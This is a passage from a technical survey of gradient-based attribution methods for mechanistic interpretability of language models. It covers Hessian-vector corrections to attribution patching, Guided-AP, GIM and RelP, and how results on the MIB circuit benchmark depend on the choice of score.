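| $\gamma = 1$ | 1.2 | −0.2 |
| Positive contributions only | 1 | 0 |

As $\gamma$ increases, the rule approaches the $z^+$ rule. A researcher who raised $\gamma$ to make the scores less noisy could therefore make the scores depend less on the output being explained.

The residual stream should slow any convergence, because each layer adds only a small update to it. If a layer adds 0.1 times the matrix $A$, it multiplies the two directions by 1.3 and 1.1 instead of 3 and 1. After five layers, the first direction is 2.3 times as large as the second, rather than 243 times. But after 32 layers the ratio is about 210. Sixt and colleagues also found convergence in ResNet-50, despite its skip connections. A deep transformer with a positive-only rule could have the same problem.

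I found no weight-randomisation test of RelP, AttnLRP or GIM from 2025 or 2026, so the case for these methods rests on the form of their rules and on other experiments. The most relevant experiment is Jafari and colleagues' comparison with activation patching, because it checks the scores against effects measured in the trained model. This is a more direct standard than research on saliency maps had.

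RelP and attribution patching use the same activation differences, so RelP's large gain over attribution patching for the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large must come from its coefficients. That gain would be hard to explain if the coefficients did not reflect the model. The activation differences may still account for much of RelP's performance once the coefficients are less noisy. Ranking the components by the size of their activation differences alone would show how much.

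That comparison would also be useful for the clean gradient. Adebayo and colleagues found that the input's structure can dominate the product of input and gradient, especially when only absolute values count. Attribution patching similarly multiplies activation differences by gradients, and researchers usually rank components by the absolute value of the result. Randomising later layers doesn't change the activation differences of earlier components, so part of their ranking could stay the same under any backward rule.

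Passing a randomisation test would not be enough to show that a modified backward pass reflects the model. For example, a method that freezes attention weights in the backward pass omits all effects through queries and keys. Randomising the query and key weights would still change the method's scores, because it would change the attention weights computed in the forward pass.

A more informative test would keep the trained model and change the output score, for example from the logit of "Mary" to that of an unrelated word. Researchers could then measure each component's effect on both scores by activation patching and check whether the estimated ranking changes in the same way as the measured one. A converging rule would give nearly the same coefficients for both words, even where the measured effects differed.

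## Correcting the clean gradient instead of perturbing it

Researchers can also keep the clean gradient and correct for its error. Attribution patching drops every term of the Taylor expansion after the first-order one, so one correction is to compute the second-order term too. Another is to patch a few components, measure the error in their estimates, and use it to adjust the estimates for the rest.

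### The Hessian-vector product

The next term is $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^\top H\delta$, where $\delta$ is the change in activation and $H$, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives. Computing the whole matrix is impractical. The residual stream of Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 entries at each position, so the Hessian for a single position has 5.3 million entries.

The correction needs only the vector $H\delta$, called a Hessian-vector product, which describes how the gradient changes as the activation moves in the direction of the patch. Two backward passes are enough to compute it:

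1. Backpropagate from the output score to get the gradient $g$, keeping a record of the calculation.
2. Multiply $g$ by $\delta$ entry by entry, add up the products, and backpropagate from that single number to the activation.

For example, suppose an activation has two entries, $a$ and $b$, and the score is $M = ab$. The gradient is $(b, a)$, and multiplying it by the change gives $b\,\delta_a + a\,\delta_b$. The derivative of this sum with respect to $a$ and $b$, with $\delta$ held fixed, is $(\delta_b, \delta_a)$, which is $H\delta$. Multiplying by the change again and halving gives $\delta_a\delta_b$, which is exactly the part of the effect that the gradient leaves out.

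In *How to compute Hessian-vector products?*, a 2024 blog post for the machine-learning conference ICLR, Dagréou, Ablin and colleagues timed Hessian-vector products with respect to a model's weights. These took two to three times as long as a gradient in the software framework JAX, and about four to five times as long for two transformers in another framework, PyTorch.

### One step or several

Zhang and Wang proposed this correction for attribution patching in June 2026. Their corrected estimate is

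$$\hat{\Delta}_{\text{HVP}} = \nabla_a M \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\delta.$$

For example, the score $M = \ln(1 + a)$ rises more and more slowly as $a$ increases. At the clean value $a = 0$, its slope is 1 and its second derivative is −1.

| Corrupted value | True effect | Gradient alone | With the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.405 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| 3 | 1.386 | 3 | −1.5 |

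The correction cuts the error by two thirds for the small patch, but for the large one it overshoots so far that the estimate has the wrong sign. It overshoots because the formula assumes constant curvature along the path, while the actual curvature shrinks from −1 at $a = 0$ to −1/16 at $a = 3$.

The multi-step version divides the patch into $K$ equal steps and recalculates both derivatives at the start of each one:

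$$\hat{\Delta}_{K} = \sum_{j=0}^{K-1}\Big(s\cdot\nabla M(a + js) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,s^\top H(a + js)\,s\Big), \qquad s = \delta/K.$$

With three steps, the large patch gets $0.5 + 0.375 + 0.278 = 1.153$. Six steps give 1.337, close to the true 1.386.

If $L_3$ is the fastest rate at which the Hessian changes along the path, the error is at most $L_3\|\delta\|^3/(6K^2)$. Each step is $K$ times shorter than the whole patch, so its error bound is $K^3$ times smaller, and the total bound is the sum over $K$ steps. Doubling the number of steps therefore cuts the bound to a quarter.

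Averaging the ordinary gradient at the midpoints of the same $K$ steps achieves this rate without second derivatives. Its error bound is $L_3\|\delta\|^3/(24K^2)$, a quarter of the bound for corrected steps, and it takes half as many backward passes. In the saturated sigmoid example, where the true effect is −0.4975, a single corrected step gives only −0.059 because the second derivative is also close to zero on the flat part of the curve. Five corrected steps give −0.488, and five midpoints give −0.498.

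### Flagging doubtful estimates

Zhang and Wang also use the curvature term as a warning. Their reliability score divides it by the first-order estimate:

$$\tilde{R} = \frac{|\delta^\top H\delta|}{2\,|\hat{\Delta}|}.$$

In the logarithm example, the score is 0.25 for the small patch and 1.5 for the large one. A score near 1 means the correction is about as large as the estimate.

They recommend screening all components with attribution patching and correcting only those whose score exceeds a threshold. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of components, including 89% of those whose estimates were off by more than half. Only 36% of the flagged estimates were that far off. The score worked much better after they excluded the quarter of components with the smallest effects, where even a tiny error is large relative to the effect.

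On indirect object identification in GPT-2, correcting only the flagged heads gave 97% of the full improvement with 28% of the compute. The 28% seems to leave out the compute used for flagging. The score contains $\delta^\top H\delta$, so calculating it for a component already gives the single-step correction. Flagging can save compute only if the follow-up takes more compute than that correction, as the multi-step version and activation patching do.

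### Accuracy on attention heads

The experiments covered five model families, from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to Gemma-2-9B. The tasks were indirect object identification, the greater-than task and factual recall. The table gives the average error for the five heads with the largest measured effects, as a percentage of the full range of effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One step | Five steps | Integrated gradients, ten points | GIM |
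|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 54.7 |
| GPT-2, greater-than | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 | 33.0 | 41.4 |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 | 34.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 | 77.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | – | 30.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | – | 71.4 |

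Five steps reduced the error by 82% for indirect object identification in Llama-3.1-8B, but by only 8% for factual recall in the same model. The single step overshot in Pythia-410M and more than doubled the error.

Zhang and Wang compared the multi-step correction with the version of integrated gradients that changes one head at a time. Five corrected steps and ten gradient points both take ten backward passes per head. With these settings, they found no significant difference on seven of nine tasks. The multi-step correction did better on the other two, by 0.3 and 0.2 percentage points.

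They also report that on indirect object identification in Pythia-410M, the correction had an error of 18.0% with ten backward passes, against 18.5% for integrated gradients with 35. But integrated gradients had a lower error than either, 17.3%, with only ten points, so this comparison doesn't show that the correction is 3.5 times as efficient.

It is also odd that the extra points didn't help. Both methods should approach the exact effect as the number of points grows, yet on factual recall in Gemma-2-2B both stopped at about 41% error. The remaining error probably comes from something that more points won't fix, such as a mismatch between what the methods integrate and what the patching run measured.

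### Recovering known circuits

For indirect object identification in GPT-2, the estimated top ten heads included 90% of the ten most important heads after the single-step correction, up from 80%. For the top 20, the share rose from 95% to 100%. Head 11 of layer 4, the false negative described earlier, moved up from 27th to 12th, although its corrected estimate of 0.404 was still about half of its measured effect.

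On the greater-than task in GPT-2, five steps raised recovery of the top five heads from 70.1% to 83.2%, compared with 73.0% for integrated gradients. In Pythia-410M, one step raised it from 76.0% to 80.4%, and five steps did no better.

The correction hardly changed the overall rankings. Kendall's $\tau$ went from 0.568 to 0.567 for indirect object identification in GPT-2, and from 0.719 to 0.734 for factual recall in Gemma-2-2B. The correction mostly moved a few heads across the cutoff, which matters for deciding what belongs in a circuit but has little effect on a correlation over all heads.

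### Local curvature and joint effects

GIM had a larger error than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks, and it usually recovered fewer of the top heads. Zhang and Wang object that GIM, like AtP\*, corrects only the curvature at the patched component.

This description fits GIM no better than it fits GradDrop. GIM changes the gradient at every softmax, normalisation step and product on the path from a component to the output, so its changes accumulate.

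In a smaller comparison by Zhang and Wang, with 20 prompts in Pythia-410M, the error for attention heads fell from 4.4% to 2.9% with AtP\*, to 2.6% with GIM, and to 1.0% with the second-order correction.

A better explanation for GIM's poor results is that it estimates a different quantity. In the earlier example of two redundant keys, a perfect second-order correction would give one key its individual effect of −0.0033, whereas GIM is designed to give it credit for the joint effect of −0.330. Edin and colleagues say that which estimate is right depends on whether the change being studied would alter several interacting attention scores.

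Results on the MIB benchmark fit this explanation. One of its measures is the share of the logit difference that remains when all but the highest-scoring edges are patched, averaged over circuit sizes. It can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out edges that work against the correct answer. Six settings have results in both Edin et al. and Zhang and Wang. GIM scored higher than the five-step correction in five of them and tied in the sixth. On indirect object identification, GIM scored 3.54 against 2.15 in Gemma-2-2B, and both scored 2.24 in GPT-2. These scores come from separate papers, but the two papers' scores for basic EAP are nearly the same in five of the six settings.

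GIM's advantage depends on the measure. MIB also measures how far a circuit's behaviour is from the full model's. On that measure, GIM did about as well as EAP-IG, while the five-step correction beat EAP-IG in five of the six settings.

### Learning from a few exact measurements

In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues, a team that includes both Zhang and Wang, introduced Guided-AP, which needs no second derivatives. It patches a small number of components exactly and uses their errors to correct the estimates of the others:

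$$\hat{\Delta}_i = \begin{cases} \Delta_i & \text{if component } i \text{ was patched},\\ g_i + c_i & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $\Delta_i$ is the measured effect, $g_i$ is the attribution patching estimate and $c_i$ is the learned correction.

The method has two settings. The within-prompt setting relies on the tendency of errors on one prompt to share a sign. For each MLP layer, it makes 256 measurements:

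1. Sort the neurons by the size of their estimates, divide them into eight equal groups and patch eight neurons chosen at random from each group.
2. Calculate the error of each of these 64 estimates and take the median.
3. Patch the 192 remaining neurons with the largest estimates.
4. Add the median error to the estimate of every neuron that has not been patched.

The median keeps a few very large errors from distorting the correction. If five errors are 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.9, the median is 0.02 but the mean is 0.19, and adding 0.19 would make most estimates worse. Random sampling also matters. When Zhang and colleagues instead took the median error of the 256 neurons with the largest estimates, the correction nearly doubled the average error on two of three tasks in Gemma-2-9B, because those neurons are not typical.

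Guided-AP lowered the average error more than spending the same running time on patching the neurons with the largest estimates. In Gemma-2-9B, its error was 17% lower for indirect object identification, 20% lower for subject–verb agreement and 26% lower for factual recall. The reductions were 11% to 24% in Qwen3-14B and 14% to 18% in Qwen3-32B.

The error was already small before these reductions. In one comparison on Gemma-2-9B, the total error for factual recall fell from about 1.7% of the total effect to 1.2%. Whether the method saves time depends on the accuracy required. For indirect object identification, patching the largest estimates took 7.9 times as long as Guided-AP to bring the error below 1%. For subject–verb agreement, 32 direct measurements reached that target in less time than Guided-AP. For factual recall, Guided-AP didn't reach it.

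### Lower error with almost the same ranking

Guided-AP and direct patching both found nearly all of the ten most important neurons in Gemma-2-9B, so the lower error did little to improve the top of the ranking.

Suppose 10,000 unpatched neurons each have an effect 0.001 larger than their estimate. Adding 0.001 to every estimate removes a total error of 10 but can't change the order of the signed scores. In a ranking by absolute value, two of these neurons can swap places only if their estimates have opposite signs and differ in size by less than 0.002. The reduction in total error comes from thousands of small corrections, while the top of the ranking depends on a few large effects, most of which both methods measure directly.

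A shared correction also can't fix a serious false negative. If a neuron has an effect of 5 and an estimate of 0, the correction would raise the estimate to only 0.001. Guided-AP would find the neuron only if it were in the random sample, and each of the 14,336 neurons in a Gemma-2-9B layer has a 1 in 224 chance of being sampled.

### Reusing errors across prompts

The across-prompt setting relies on each component's errors recurring from prompt to prompt. Zhang and colleagues made 1,600 exact measurements on 50 calibration prompts, then estimated each attention head's average effect over 100 new prompts. For every head they had measured, they added its mean calibration error to that estimate. The mean is appropriate because the target is also an average.

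For factual recall, this correction lowered the error of the average effects by 75% in Qwen3-8B and 79% in Qwen2.5-7B, without any patching on the new prompts. The calibration measurements covered only 13% and 18% of the heads, respectively, and the other heads kept their original estimates. Using these measurements directly as estimates of the average effects gave 6 to 15 times as much error as using them to correct attribution patching.

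Results on the other tasks were much weaker, with no clear improvement for subject–verb agreement and a 52% rise in error for indirect object identification in Qwen2.5-7B. The calibration step measures each head mainly on prompts where the estimate for that head is large, and the errors on those prompts may not be typical. A correction helps only if it has the same sign as the head's true average error and is less than twice as large.

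Calibration also takes compute, so the correction is worthwhile only when it is applied to enough prompts. Zhang and colleagues projected that number at about 500 to 2,700 in the cases where the correction helped. For an analysis of 100 prompts, using the same compute for direct patching was better in every case.

Calibration errors can also guide which heads to patch on later prompts. Over a projected 10,000 prompts, with 16 heads patched on each, this lowered the average error by 12% for indirect object identification in Qwen3-8B but raised it by 29% in Qwen2.5-7B. Neither way of reusing errors reliably improved recall of the ten most important heads. In some indirect object identification runs with 16 measurements per prompt, recall was 3 to 7 percentage points lower.

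### The cost of second derivatives

Zhang and colleagues timed several corrections on the same hardware. The table shows results for indirect object identification in Gemma-2-9B, with the error as a percentage of the total effect. They applied the second-order corrections and integrated gradients to the 256 neurons with the largest estimates.

| Method | Error | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.47 | 0.3 |
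| Patching the largest estimates | 1.29 | 2.6 |
| One-step correction | 1.32 | 18.7 |
| Five-step correction | 1.31 | 169.2 |
| Integrated gradients, four points | 1.31 | 73.8 |
| Guided-AP | 0.95 | 2.7 |
| Patching every neuron | 0 | 125.2 |

Correcting 256 neurons with five steps took longer than patching all 14,336 neurons. A single activation patch is exact and takes one forward pass, while even the one-step correction needs a forward pass and two backward passes. Forward passes are also easy to batch. In a separate test on attention heads, one Hessian-vector product took about as long as 15 exact measurements.

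The second-order correction can therefore save compute only if one product serves many components. Zhang and Wang describe such a version, which changes all the components at once and reads off a correction for each. But the curvature term for component $i$ then becomes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta_i^\top H_{ii}\,\delta_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{j \neq i}\delta_i^\top H_{ij}\,\delta_j,$$

and the sum contains its interactions with every other component. In the model where two components are both necessary, $M = ab$ with both activations going from 1 to 0, the gradient correctly estimates that patching A lowers the score by 1. The shared correction changes this estimate to −½, the same value that integrated gradients gives when both components move together.

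These interactions can be much larger than the term the correction needs. For indirect object identification in Qwen3-8B, Zhang and colleagues compared the combined size of each head's interactions (the square root of the sum of their squares) with the head's own curvature. The median ratio rose from 5.8 with 32 heads to 77 with all 1,152.

Zhang and Wang are inconsistent about which version's compute they are estimating. They rule out ten-point integrated gradients on Llama-3.1-8B because it would take about 25 GPU-days per task. Yet they ran the five-step correction on that model, and by their own count it needs as many backward passes per head as ten-point integrated gradients.

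## How the choice of gradient changes the ranking

GIM estimates the effects of single attention heads less accurately than plain attribution patching does, but it leads on one of the two main scores of a public benchmark for finding circuits. These results are compatible because the two tests use different criteria for a good ranking. Any comparison of gradients therefore depends on the test, and changing the test sometimes reverses the order of the methods.

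### What each test rewards

Researchers judge rankings in four main ways.

| Test | What counts as correct | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with activation patching | The measured effect of every component | A serious error on one important component |
| Recall of the largest effects | The components with the largest measured effects | Components that matter only together |
| Recovery of a known circuit | A circuit from an earlier study | Components that the earlier study overlooked |
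| Patching everything outside the circuit | The behaviour that remains | Errors in the scores of single components |

The first two tests use separate effects as the ground truth. Kramár and colleagues' "cost of verified recall" is a version of the second test that also counts compute.

Two methods can recover a known circuit equally well and still pick very different heads. *Beyond Patching* compares EAP-IG with a new method, Spectral Circuit Analysis, on the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues identified in GPT-2 Small. Each method's top ten heads all belong to that circuit, but because the circuit has 26 heads, the two lists could have none in common.

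In one setting, Mueller and colleagues trained a model to do indirect object identification with a circuit they already knew, so they didn't have to rely on earlier studies. They then measured how often a random edge from the circuit ranked above a random edge from outside it, where chance is 50%. Plain EAP scored 73%. EAP-IG scored 71% when it blended the token embeddings and 81% when it blended the activations. Blending embeddings gave no gain here, although it helps a great deal elsewhere.

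### Two scores for circuits

Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, MIB, uses the fourth kind of test. It covers four models and four tasks: indirect object identification, arithmetic with numbers of up to two digits, multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions in an easy and a hard set. For each combination that a model can handle, they build circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. They patch every edge outside the circuit with its corrupted activation and calculate the circuit's faithfulness,

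$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

Here $m$ is the logit difference, $C$ the circuit, $N$ the full model and $\varnothing$ the model with every edge patched. A faithfulness of 0 means that the circuit recovers nothing, and 1 means that it has the same logit difference as the full model. If $C_k$ is the circuit with a fraction $k$ of the edges, the two scores are

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk.$$

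Higher values are better for the integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR), and lower values are better for the integrated circuit–model distance (CMD). Circuits that matched the model exactly at every size would have a CPR of 1 and a CMD of 0.

Suppose a model has four edges, A, B, C and D, that add 5, 3, −4 and 1 to the logit difference, making it 5. Even a method that measures all four effects exactly can add edges to the circuit in two different orders.

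| Order | Faithfulness with 1, 2, 3 and 4 edges | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| By signed effect: A, B, D, C | 1, 1.6, 1.8, 1 | 1.225 | 0.475 |
| By absolute effect: A, C, B, D | 1, 0.2, 0.8, 1 | 0.625 | 0.375 |

The signed order adds the harmful edge C last, so its circuits do better than the full model. This raises CPR but also increases the distance from the model's real behaviour. The absolute order includes C early and gets the better CMD. On the benchmark, researchers build circuits from signed scores for CPR and from absolute scores for CMD.

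Large circuits dominate both scores. With the ten sizes that Mueller and colleagues use, the circuit with half the edges accounts for 40% of the total weight, the full model for 25%, and the circuit with a fifth of the edges for 20%. The seven circuits with at most 10% of the edges account for only 15% in total. Random rankings recover almost nothing until the last step, from half the edges to all of them, but that step alone gives a CPR of 0.25, which is about their whole score. A researcher examining the top 1% of edges therefore learns little about them from either score.

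### Results on the benchmark

The table combines results from Mueller and colleagues and from Edin and colleagues. The averages cover eleven combinations of model and task, and the five middle columns show CPR for some of them.

| Method | Average CPR | GPT-2, indirect object | Qwen-2.5, indirect object | Gemma-2, indirect object | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice | Llama-3.1, hard science | Average CMD |
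|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| EAP, clean gradient | 0.93 | 1.20 | 0.26 | 1.29 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG, blended activations | 1.30 | 1.82 | 1.63 | 2.07 | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.10 |
| EAP-IG, blended embeddings | 1.56 | 1.85 | 1.63 | 3.20 | 1.16 | 0.98 | 0.07 |
| GIM | 2.13 | 2.24 | 2.02 | 3.54 | 2.47 | 1.65 | 0.07 |
| Uniform gradient sampling | – | 0.97 | 0.98 | – | 1.17 | – | – |
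| Exact edge patching | – | 2.30 | 1.21 | – | 0.85 | – | – |

On CPR, GIM comes first in ten of the eleven combinations, and exact edge patching beats it in the other. EAP-IG with blended embeddings improves on the clean gradient in all eleven, but the version that blends activations does worse than the clean gradient in four.

A circuit can have a high CPR without resembling the model. For GIM to reach a CPR of 3.54 on Gemma-2, its circuits below full size must have an average faithfulness of about 4.4 under the benchmark's weighting, which means they favour the right name far more strongly than Gemma-2 does. Such circuits are useful for finding the edges that support an answer, but they leave out whatever weakens that preference in the full model.

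Uniform gradient sampling trains its circuits to preserve the model's behaviour, so a CPR near 1 is roughly its target, even though its scores look poor by comparison. Its CMD is 0.03 for indirect object identification in both GPT-2 and Qwen-2.5, but 0.20 for multiple choice.

### Why GIM leads on only one score

The average CMD is 0.068 for EAP-IG with blended embeddings, 0.074 for GIM and 0.075 for the clean gradient. The three methods perform almost equally when signs are ignored, but very differently when signs are taken into account.

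The clearest case is indirect object identification in Qwen-2.5. Ranking edges by the clean gradient's signed scores gives a CPR of 0.26, no better than random. Ranking them by the absolute values of the same scores gives a CMD of 0.15, compared with 0.72 for random rankings. The clean gradient seems to give many of the important edges large scores but some of them the wrong sign, which puts those edges at the bottom of the signed ranking.

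Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM leads on CPR because it better separates positive from negative contributions, but they don't test this. A direct test would compare the sign of each estimate with the sign of the measured effect, for both GIM and the clean gradient on the same edges.

GIM freezes the denominator in normalisation, which could plausibly affect the signs of scores. In the earlier example, this changed one entry's score from −0.384 to 0, moving it up a signed ranking but down an absolute one. Freezing the denominator can therefore affect the two benchmark scores differently.

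CMD also leaves little room for improvement. On indirect object identification and arithmetic in Llama-3.1, the clean gradient, EAP-IG and GIM all score 0.01 or less. Two quite different rankings could both reach 0.01, because a circuit that keeps half or a fifth of the edges can score well despite many mistakes in the ranking.

Edin and colleagues consider CMD flawed because a method that correctly finds a strongly negative edge will include it early, which lowers faithfulness and worsens the score. The score does not always worsen, but it does when the harmful edge is larger than the helpful ones. In the four-edge example, a method that finds C gets a CMD of 0.375, better than the 0.475 for a method that overlooks C and produces the order A, B, D, C. But if the effects are 4, 3, −5 and 3, a method that finds C puts it first and gets 1.075, while a method that overlooks it gets 0.525.

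### When exact measurements give a worse circuit

Exact edge patching measures the effects that EAP estimates, so it should perform best if the best circuit consists of the edges with the largest separate effects. It comes first on GPT-2, with a CPR of 2.30. But on indirect object identification in Qwen-2.5, its CPR is 1.21, against 1.63 for EAP-IG and 2.02 for GIM, and its CMD is 0.49, much worse than the clean gradient's 0.15. On multiple choice in Qwen-2.5, its CPR of 0.85 equals the clean gradient's.

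Mueller and colleagues give two possible reasons. First, exact patching is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, which makes its averages noisier. The second reason would remain even with unlimited compute. Exact patching changes one edge at a time, while the benchmark patches everything outside the circuit together, so a circuit can leave out redundant edges because each looked unimportant on its own.

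The results can't separate these two explanations. Running exact patching and EAP on the same small set of prompts would show how much of the gap comes from noise. Mueller and colleagues also point out that uniform gradient sampling evaluates many edges at once but doesn't rank first, though for the reason given above, its low CPR is weak evidence.

In the model with a known circuit, exact patching did worse than chance, ranking circuit edges above other edges only 28% of the time. Noise alone should push this figure towards 50%. Reversing the ranking would give 72%, close to the clean gradient's result, so the signs of the scores may again be part of the problem.

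Whatever the cause, the most accurate estimate of separate effects need not give the best circuit, which fits the earlier explanation of GIM's results.

### Newer entries

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes an open competition that added eight methods from three teams. The table gives CPR for the best-documented entries, with EAP-IG and GIM for comparison.

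| Method | GPT-2, indirect object | Qwen-2.5, indirect object | Gemma-2, indirect object | Llama-3.1, indirect object | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, blended embeddings | 1.85 | 1.63 | 3.20 | 2.08 | 1.16 |
| Average of EAP and both EAP-IG versions | 2.11 | 1.88 | – | – | 0.79 |
| The same average with a trained mask added | 2.43 | 1.88 | – | – | 1.19 |
| EAP-IG with different edge selection | 1.89 | 1.71 | 3.01 | 2.39 | 1.04 |
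| Scores for whole paths | 2.24 | 0.35 | – | – | 0.45 |
| GIM | 2.24 | 2.02 | 3.54 | 2.54 | 2.47 |

Small gaps between scores in this table mean little because Edin and colleagues tested GIM on the public test set, while the competition used a private one. But the EAP baseline scores are identical in both papers, so at least one paper's baselines were probably scored on the other paper's test set.

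The two averaged entries come from Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*. On indirect object identification, averaging the edge scores from the clean gradient and both forms of EAP-IG beats each of the three alone. This suggests that the errors from the three gradients partly differ, and that averaging reduces them. On multiple choice, though, the average scores below the better form of EAP-IG. The paper's best entry also includes a mask that is initialized with EAP-IG scores and then trained.

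The entry by Nikankin and colleagues keeps the gradient unchanged and selects edges differently. Some edges get a positive EAP-IG score on one sample of prompts and a negative score on another, so they rescored the edges on many resamples and dropped the unstable ones. They then filled a fixed share of the circuit with the edges that had the highest positive scores and the rest with those that had the highest absolute scores. They also used an optimisation method instead of adding edges greedily.

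Their work gives a rough idea of how much selection matters compared with the gradient. Over the nine combinations they entered, their average CPR was 1.74, against 1.68 for standard EAP-IG with blended embeddings and 2.27 for GIM. Changing the gradient therefore made a much larger difference to CPR than changing the selection. Better selection slightly improved CMD in some cases, but made it worse on multiple choice in Llama-3.1, where it was 0.45 instead of 0.14.

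Arad and colleagues conclude that the best method depends on the score. They do not compare running times, although a method that trains a mask takes far more compute than one backward pass.

RelP is harder to rank because Arora and colleagues report its CMD but not its CPR, and GIM's advantage is mostly in CPR. They adapted the benchmark's integrated-gradients code to use RelP and ran it on Llama-3.1 with three random seeds. CMD on Llama-3.1 also can't separate good methods on the two easiest tasks, where even the clean gradient scores 0.01.

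### How far the lists differ

Benchmarks compare methods by scoring the circuits they produce. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* directly compares the lists of components that EAP-IG and RelP select, in five models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. The study used six tasks with 1,000 prompts each. For each prompt, it listed the top 10% of components, counting attention heads and whole MLP blocks. A task's circuit consisted of the components listed for at least half of its prompts.

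The two methods' component scores on the same prompt have a rank correlation of only 0.36, so the difference can't come from the data. The resulting task circuits had an overlap of 0.23, measured as the number of shared components divided by the number of components in either circuit. If the circuits are the same size, about 37% of each also appears in the other. For neurons, the overlap was 0.16, which corresponds to about 28% under the same assumption.

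By comparison, EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56, meaning that about 72% of each circuit was also in the other. Switching from EAP-IG to RelP changed the circuit more than switching tasks did.

Part of the reason is that MLP blocks made up 93.5% and 98.5% of EAP-IG's circuits in the two Gemma-2 models. The top 10% of Gemma-2-2B's 234 components is 23 components, and the model has only 26 MLP blocks. If nearly all of the 23 are MLP blocks, they must include most of the 26 for every task. Two random choices of 23 from 26 would have an overlap of about 0.79. The high agreement between tasks may therefore reflect a general preference for MLP blocks more than any mechanism that the tasks share.

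RelP's circuits were somewhat more task-specific than EAP-IG's. Removing a task's own RelP circuit lowered accuracy on that task by 5.4 percentage points more than removing other tasks' circuits did, compared with 0.7 points for EAP-IG. This is mild evidence that RelP avoids a problem with some modified backward rules for image classifiers, which give nearly the same scores whatever output they are meant to explain. But different tasks also have different activation differences, and these alone could make the circuits more specific.

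The two methods also chose components at different depths. Both mostly selected from later layers, but EAP-IG took more from earlier ones.

Removing the components on different lists can still do similar damage. *Beyond Patching* tested rankings of the 144 heads in GPT-2 Small by corrupting the top heads and measuring how much of the behaviour remained. The comparison included basic EAP, EAP-IG with logit differences and EAP-IG with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Spectral Circuit Analysis did about as well as these three or better on all six tasks shown, and it did better within the top ten heads on four of them.

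That result is surprising because Spectral Circuit Analysis never uses a corrupted prompt to rank the heads. It takes gradients with respect to the model's weights on 100 prompts, each in five paraphrases, and finds the few directions that these gradients share within each layer. A head scores highly if its weights contribute a lot to those directions. Ranking heads by the size of the same gradients worked about as well as ranking them at random. A large gradient alone is therefore a poor sign of importance, at least for gradients with respect to weights.

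### Changes that don't come from the gradient

Two published rankings usually differ in more than the gradient, and some of the other choices matter as much.

The replacement value also affects the ranking. Mueller and colleagues ran EAP with the same clean gradient but replaced each activation with its average over the dataset instead of its corrupted value. Average CPR fell from 0.93 to 0.47, and average CMD rose from 0.08 to 0.19. The comparison favours corrupted values, because the benchmark also uses them to test the circuits, but it shows that the activation difference can shift a ranking about as much as the gradient can. On indirect object identification in Qwen-2.5, average values did better than corrupted ones, with a CPR of 0.71 instead of 0.26.

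When Mueller and colleagues scored whole components instead of edges, average CPR was 0.59 with the clean gradient and 0.89 with integrated gradients. These circuits score lower than edge-based ones because including a component counts all its outgoing edges toward the size limit. Averaging the gradient helped whether they scored components or edges.

The ranking of edges can change with the prompt, even within a single task. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, scored more than 79,000 edges of Gemma-2-2B on addition. He split the task into 64 subtasks by the number of digits in each operand, from one to eight, and calculated the rank correlation of edge scores between every pair of subtasks. If a correlation of 0.4 is enough to link two subtasks, all 64 form a single group. If the threshold is 0.6, they split into about five groups, such as problems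 whose operands have equal numbers of digits and problems whose first operand is longer.

Some of this reordering probably reflects real differences in how the model solves the problems, rather than an unstable gradient. The model's accuracy could change by more than 20 percentage points when the longer number moved from first to second position, so the model may use different edges for the two kinds of problem. If so, an analysis that mixes them would average over two mechanisms.

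Resampling prompts of the same kind usually changes less. Seth and colleagues describe circuits from EAP, EAP-IG and EAP-GP as highly stable across resamples. This is consistent with Nikankin and colleagues' finding that some edges change sign, because a circuit can stay mostly the same while some of its edges are unstable, especially if edges are ranked by absolute value.

Rankings averaged over many prompts can also look stable when the rankings for single prompts are not. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, the task's circuit covered a median of 88.6% of the components in a single prompt's circuit with EAP-IG, and 78.4% with RelP. For neurons, the figures were 3.9% and 4.5%. With either gradient, the selected neurons change from prompt to prompt, so the low overlap between the two methods' neuron circuits is measured on the few neurons that each happened to select repeatedly.

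The choice of output score can remove the signs of effects. *Beyond Patching* points out that the Kullback–Leibler divergence is positive for every shift in probability, whether it favours the right answer or a wrong one. Exact patching effects on this score are never negative, so ranking them by signed value gives the same order as ranking them by absolute value. EAP-IG with this score may therefore be a poor choice for finding edges that work against an answer.

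The method used to combine edge scores can reverse the ranking of two heads even when the gradient stays the same. Suppose one head has two outgoing edges with scores of 3 and −3, and another has a single edge with a score of 4. Summing the scores ranks the second head higher, 4 to 0, but summing their absolute values ranks the first head higher, 6 to 4.

| How edge scores become head scores | First head | Second head | Ranked first |
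|---|---|---|---|
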